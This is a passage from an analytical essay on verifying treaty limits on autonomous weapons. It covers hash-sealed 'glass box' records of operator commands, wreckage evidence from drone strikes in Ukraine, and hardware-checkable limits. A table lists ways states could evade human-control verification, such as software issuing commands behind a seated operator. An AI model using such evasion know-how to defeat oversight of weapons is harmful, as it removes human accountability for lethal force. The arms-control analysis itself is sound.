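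Test results for an autonomous weapon hold only for conditions like those in the tests. Cummings shows an image-recognition system that identifies a school bus when it is upright but not when it is on its side, a position that is rare on a road but common on a battlefield. Reviewers of a weapon with learned target recognition usually have no theory that predicts where its next mistake will be.

A software update can make earlier tests of a weapon irrelevant. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the exact state of each system's model and tying the weapons review to it. Retraining the model would then trigger a new review. This rule would be clearer than the Pentagon's, which depends on whether a change is substantial, but a force that updates its drones every week would need a review every week. Reviewers would probably have to automate much of the testing and focus on changes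 in how the weapon behaves.

### Why an inspection shows so little

The discussion so far assumes that the reviewer has access to the weapon and wants the truth. Treaty inspectors would have limited access, and the government they inspect might want to hide something.

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun, but a weapon that needs human consent to fire may differ by only a few lines of code from one that fires without any human involvement. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, liken converting a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one to throwing a software switch. Armed forces would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their control software. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that even if they did, technicians could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

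A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban.

Ideas for verifying limits on advanced AI don't transfer well to autonomous weapons either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a method that depends on accounting for all large-scale computing. Data centres are big and use a lot of power, but the computer in a small attack drone is small and common, so it is harder to account for.

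### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking what a weapon did after it was used, rather than trying to prove what it could do. Their treaty would require a human decision for each use of force, except for supervised defences against threats too fast for people to respond to. An international organisation would check compliance.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
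2. A computer calculates a *hash* of this record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. The station also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing.
4. The state keeps the record. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes, which tell them nothing about tactics.
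5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It recalculates each hash and compares it with the one it already holds.

Armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks routinely, so Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost little. He says researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat. The table covers some possible methods.

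| What a state does | What the records show | Would it come out? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a video later to add an approval | The hash no longer matches | Yes |
| Lets a registered drone fire without a command | A shot with no command before it | Yes, if inspectors can read the box on the drone |
| Lets one press of a button approve an hour of strikes | One command and many shots | Yes |
| Has operators approve by reflex | A press two seconds after each recommendation | Yes, but someone must decide whether it is a breach |
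| Has software issue the commands while a person sits at the console | A record that looks normal | Probably not |
| Uses drones without glass boxes | Nothing | Not from the records |

A hash can prove that nobody has changed a record since the computer sealed it, but not that the record was accurate when sealed. Newer cryptography has the same limit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which a state proves that its warhead records obey a treaty's rules without revealing the records or even how many warheads it has. A similar system might let a state prove that every logged strike has an approval without handing over the videos, but it wouldn't detect strikes that nobody logged.

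Random checks would work well against frequent cheating. If 5 per cent of a state's logged attacks had no human command and investigators examined 60 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent had no human command, the chance would be about 45 per cent.

The scheme works much better when an operator must consent to an attack than when the operator can only veto it. Consent requires a command, which can be recorded, but an operator who decides not to veto leaves the same record as one who is asleep. Gubrud and Altmann avoid most of this problem by requiring a human in the loop, but it remains for the missile defences they exempt.

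Loitering munitions also pose a problem, because the box on the weapon is destroyed with it. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station seal both records. But this leaves no independent second record, so investigators must depend on equipment that the suspected state controls.

### Evidence from wreckage

Investigators can find some evidence of whether a human was in control even if a state keeps no records or refuses to share them. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests looking for reactions faster than a human could manage, swarms too large for their operators to control, and clues in crashed drones. A drone that can't receive remote commands probably operated autonomously. An AI chip is weak evidence of autonomy, since the drone may use it only for guidance after a person has picked the target.

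Kallenborn also treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a weapon is not autonomous. That may be true of drones that recognise targets by camera, but Harpy was attacking radars long before anyone sold AI chips for drones, and a landmine needs no chip. Speed and numbers can also mislead. A hundred drones following preprogrammed routes may look like a swarm that makes its own decisions.

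Wreckage can provide evidence of how a weapon selects its targets. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined its remains and those of drones from several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer with unencrypted object-recognition code.

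Readable code is good evidence of what the drone could do but weaker evidence of what happened on that flight, because the drone might also have a mode in which an operator picks the target, and the investigators work for one side in the war. They were also lucky to find readable code, since a state hiding a treaty violation would encrypt its software or make the drone destroy it.

The case also weakens Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 argument that powerful autonomous weapons would need development and testing on a scale that is hard to conceal. That may still hold for swarms meant to destroy major weapon systems. But *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell this computer in Russia and that buyers can get it through resale markets. Monitoring factories won't reveal much about a weapon whose essential part is an ordinary product.

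Manufacturers sometimes disclose how their weapons work. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The evidence includes the Ukrainian manufacturer's own description of how the drones operate. A treaty would probably end such disclosures, because the manufacturer would be confessing to a violation.

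### Limits that outsiders can see

Rules about targets, area and duration, like those in the Geneva drafts, may be easier to check than rules about the human's role. Some of these limits depend on hardware, which a software update can't change.

| Limit | What an outsider could check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Which sensors the weapon carries, and what it hits | The target profile in the software |
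| Area | The weapon's maximum range, and where it strikes | The area the commander set |
| Duration | The fuel or battery it carries, and perhaps radar tracks | The time limit the commander set |

Inspectors could confirm some limits on a weapon from its hardware, without reading any code. A munition whose only sensor detects radar signals can't search for people, whatever its software, and one with fuel for 20 minutes can't circle a city for six hours. But an army could replace the sensor or enlarge the tank later, and most new drones carry cameras, which can be used to search for almost anything.

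If a treaty limits only autonomous weapons, observing a strike is not enough to prove a violation. Someone who films a drone hitting a person outside the permitted area still has to show that no human chose the target. A rule covering all loitering munitions, however their crews control them, would avoid this problem but would also restrict weapons that few states want to give up.

Sealed orders could fill part of the gap. Before each launch, a commander could write an order specifying the target profile, the area and the time limit, and a glass box could store its hash. If a strike later looked suspicious, the state would reveal the order and investigators would compare it with the place and time of impact. The treaty would have to allow only one sealed order per weapon, or a state could seal several and reveal whichever best matched the strike. This would also work for a fire-and-forget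 weapon such as the Harpy, because the decision that matters comes before launch.

Governments currently show little interest in such arrangements. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. States can also agree on rules without inspections, and Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures. But a state would gain little by cheating on that ban, whereas a drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio link may win a battle.

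How much doubt to tolerate is both a political and a technical question. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need, and according to War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a seismologist. That year they signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, which would have required intrusive inspections.
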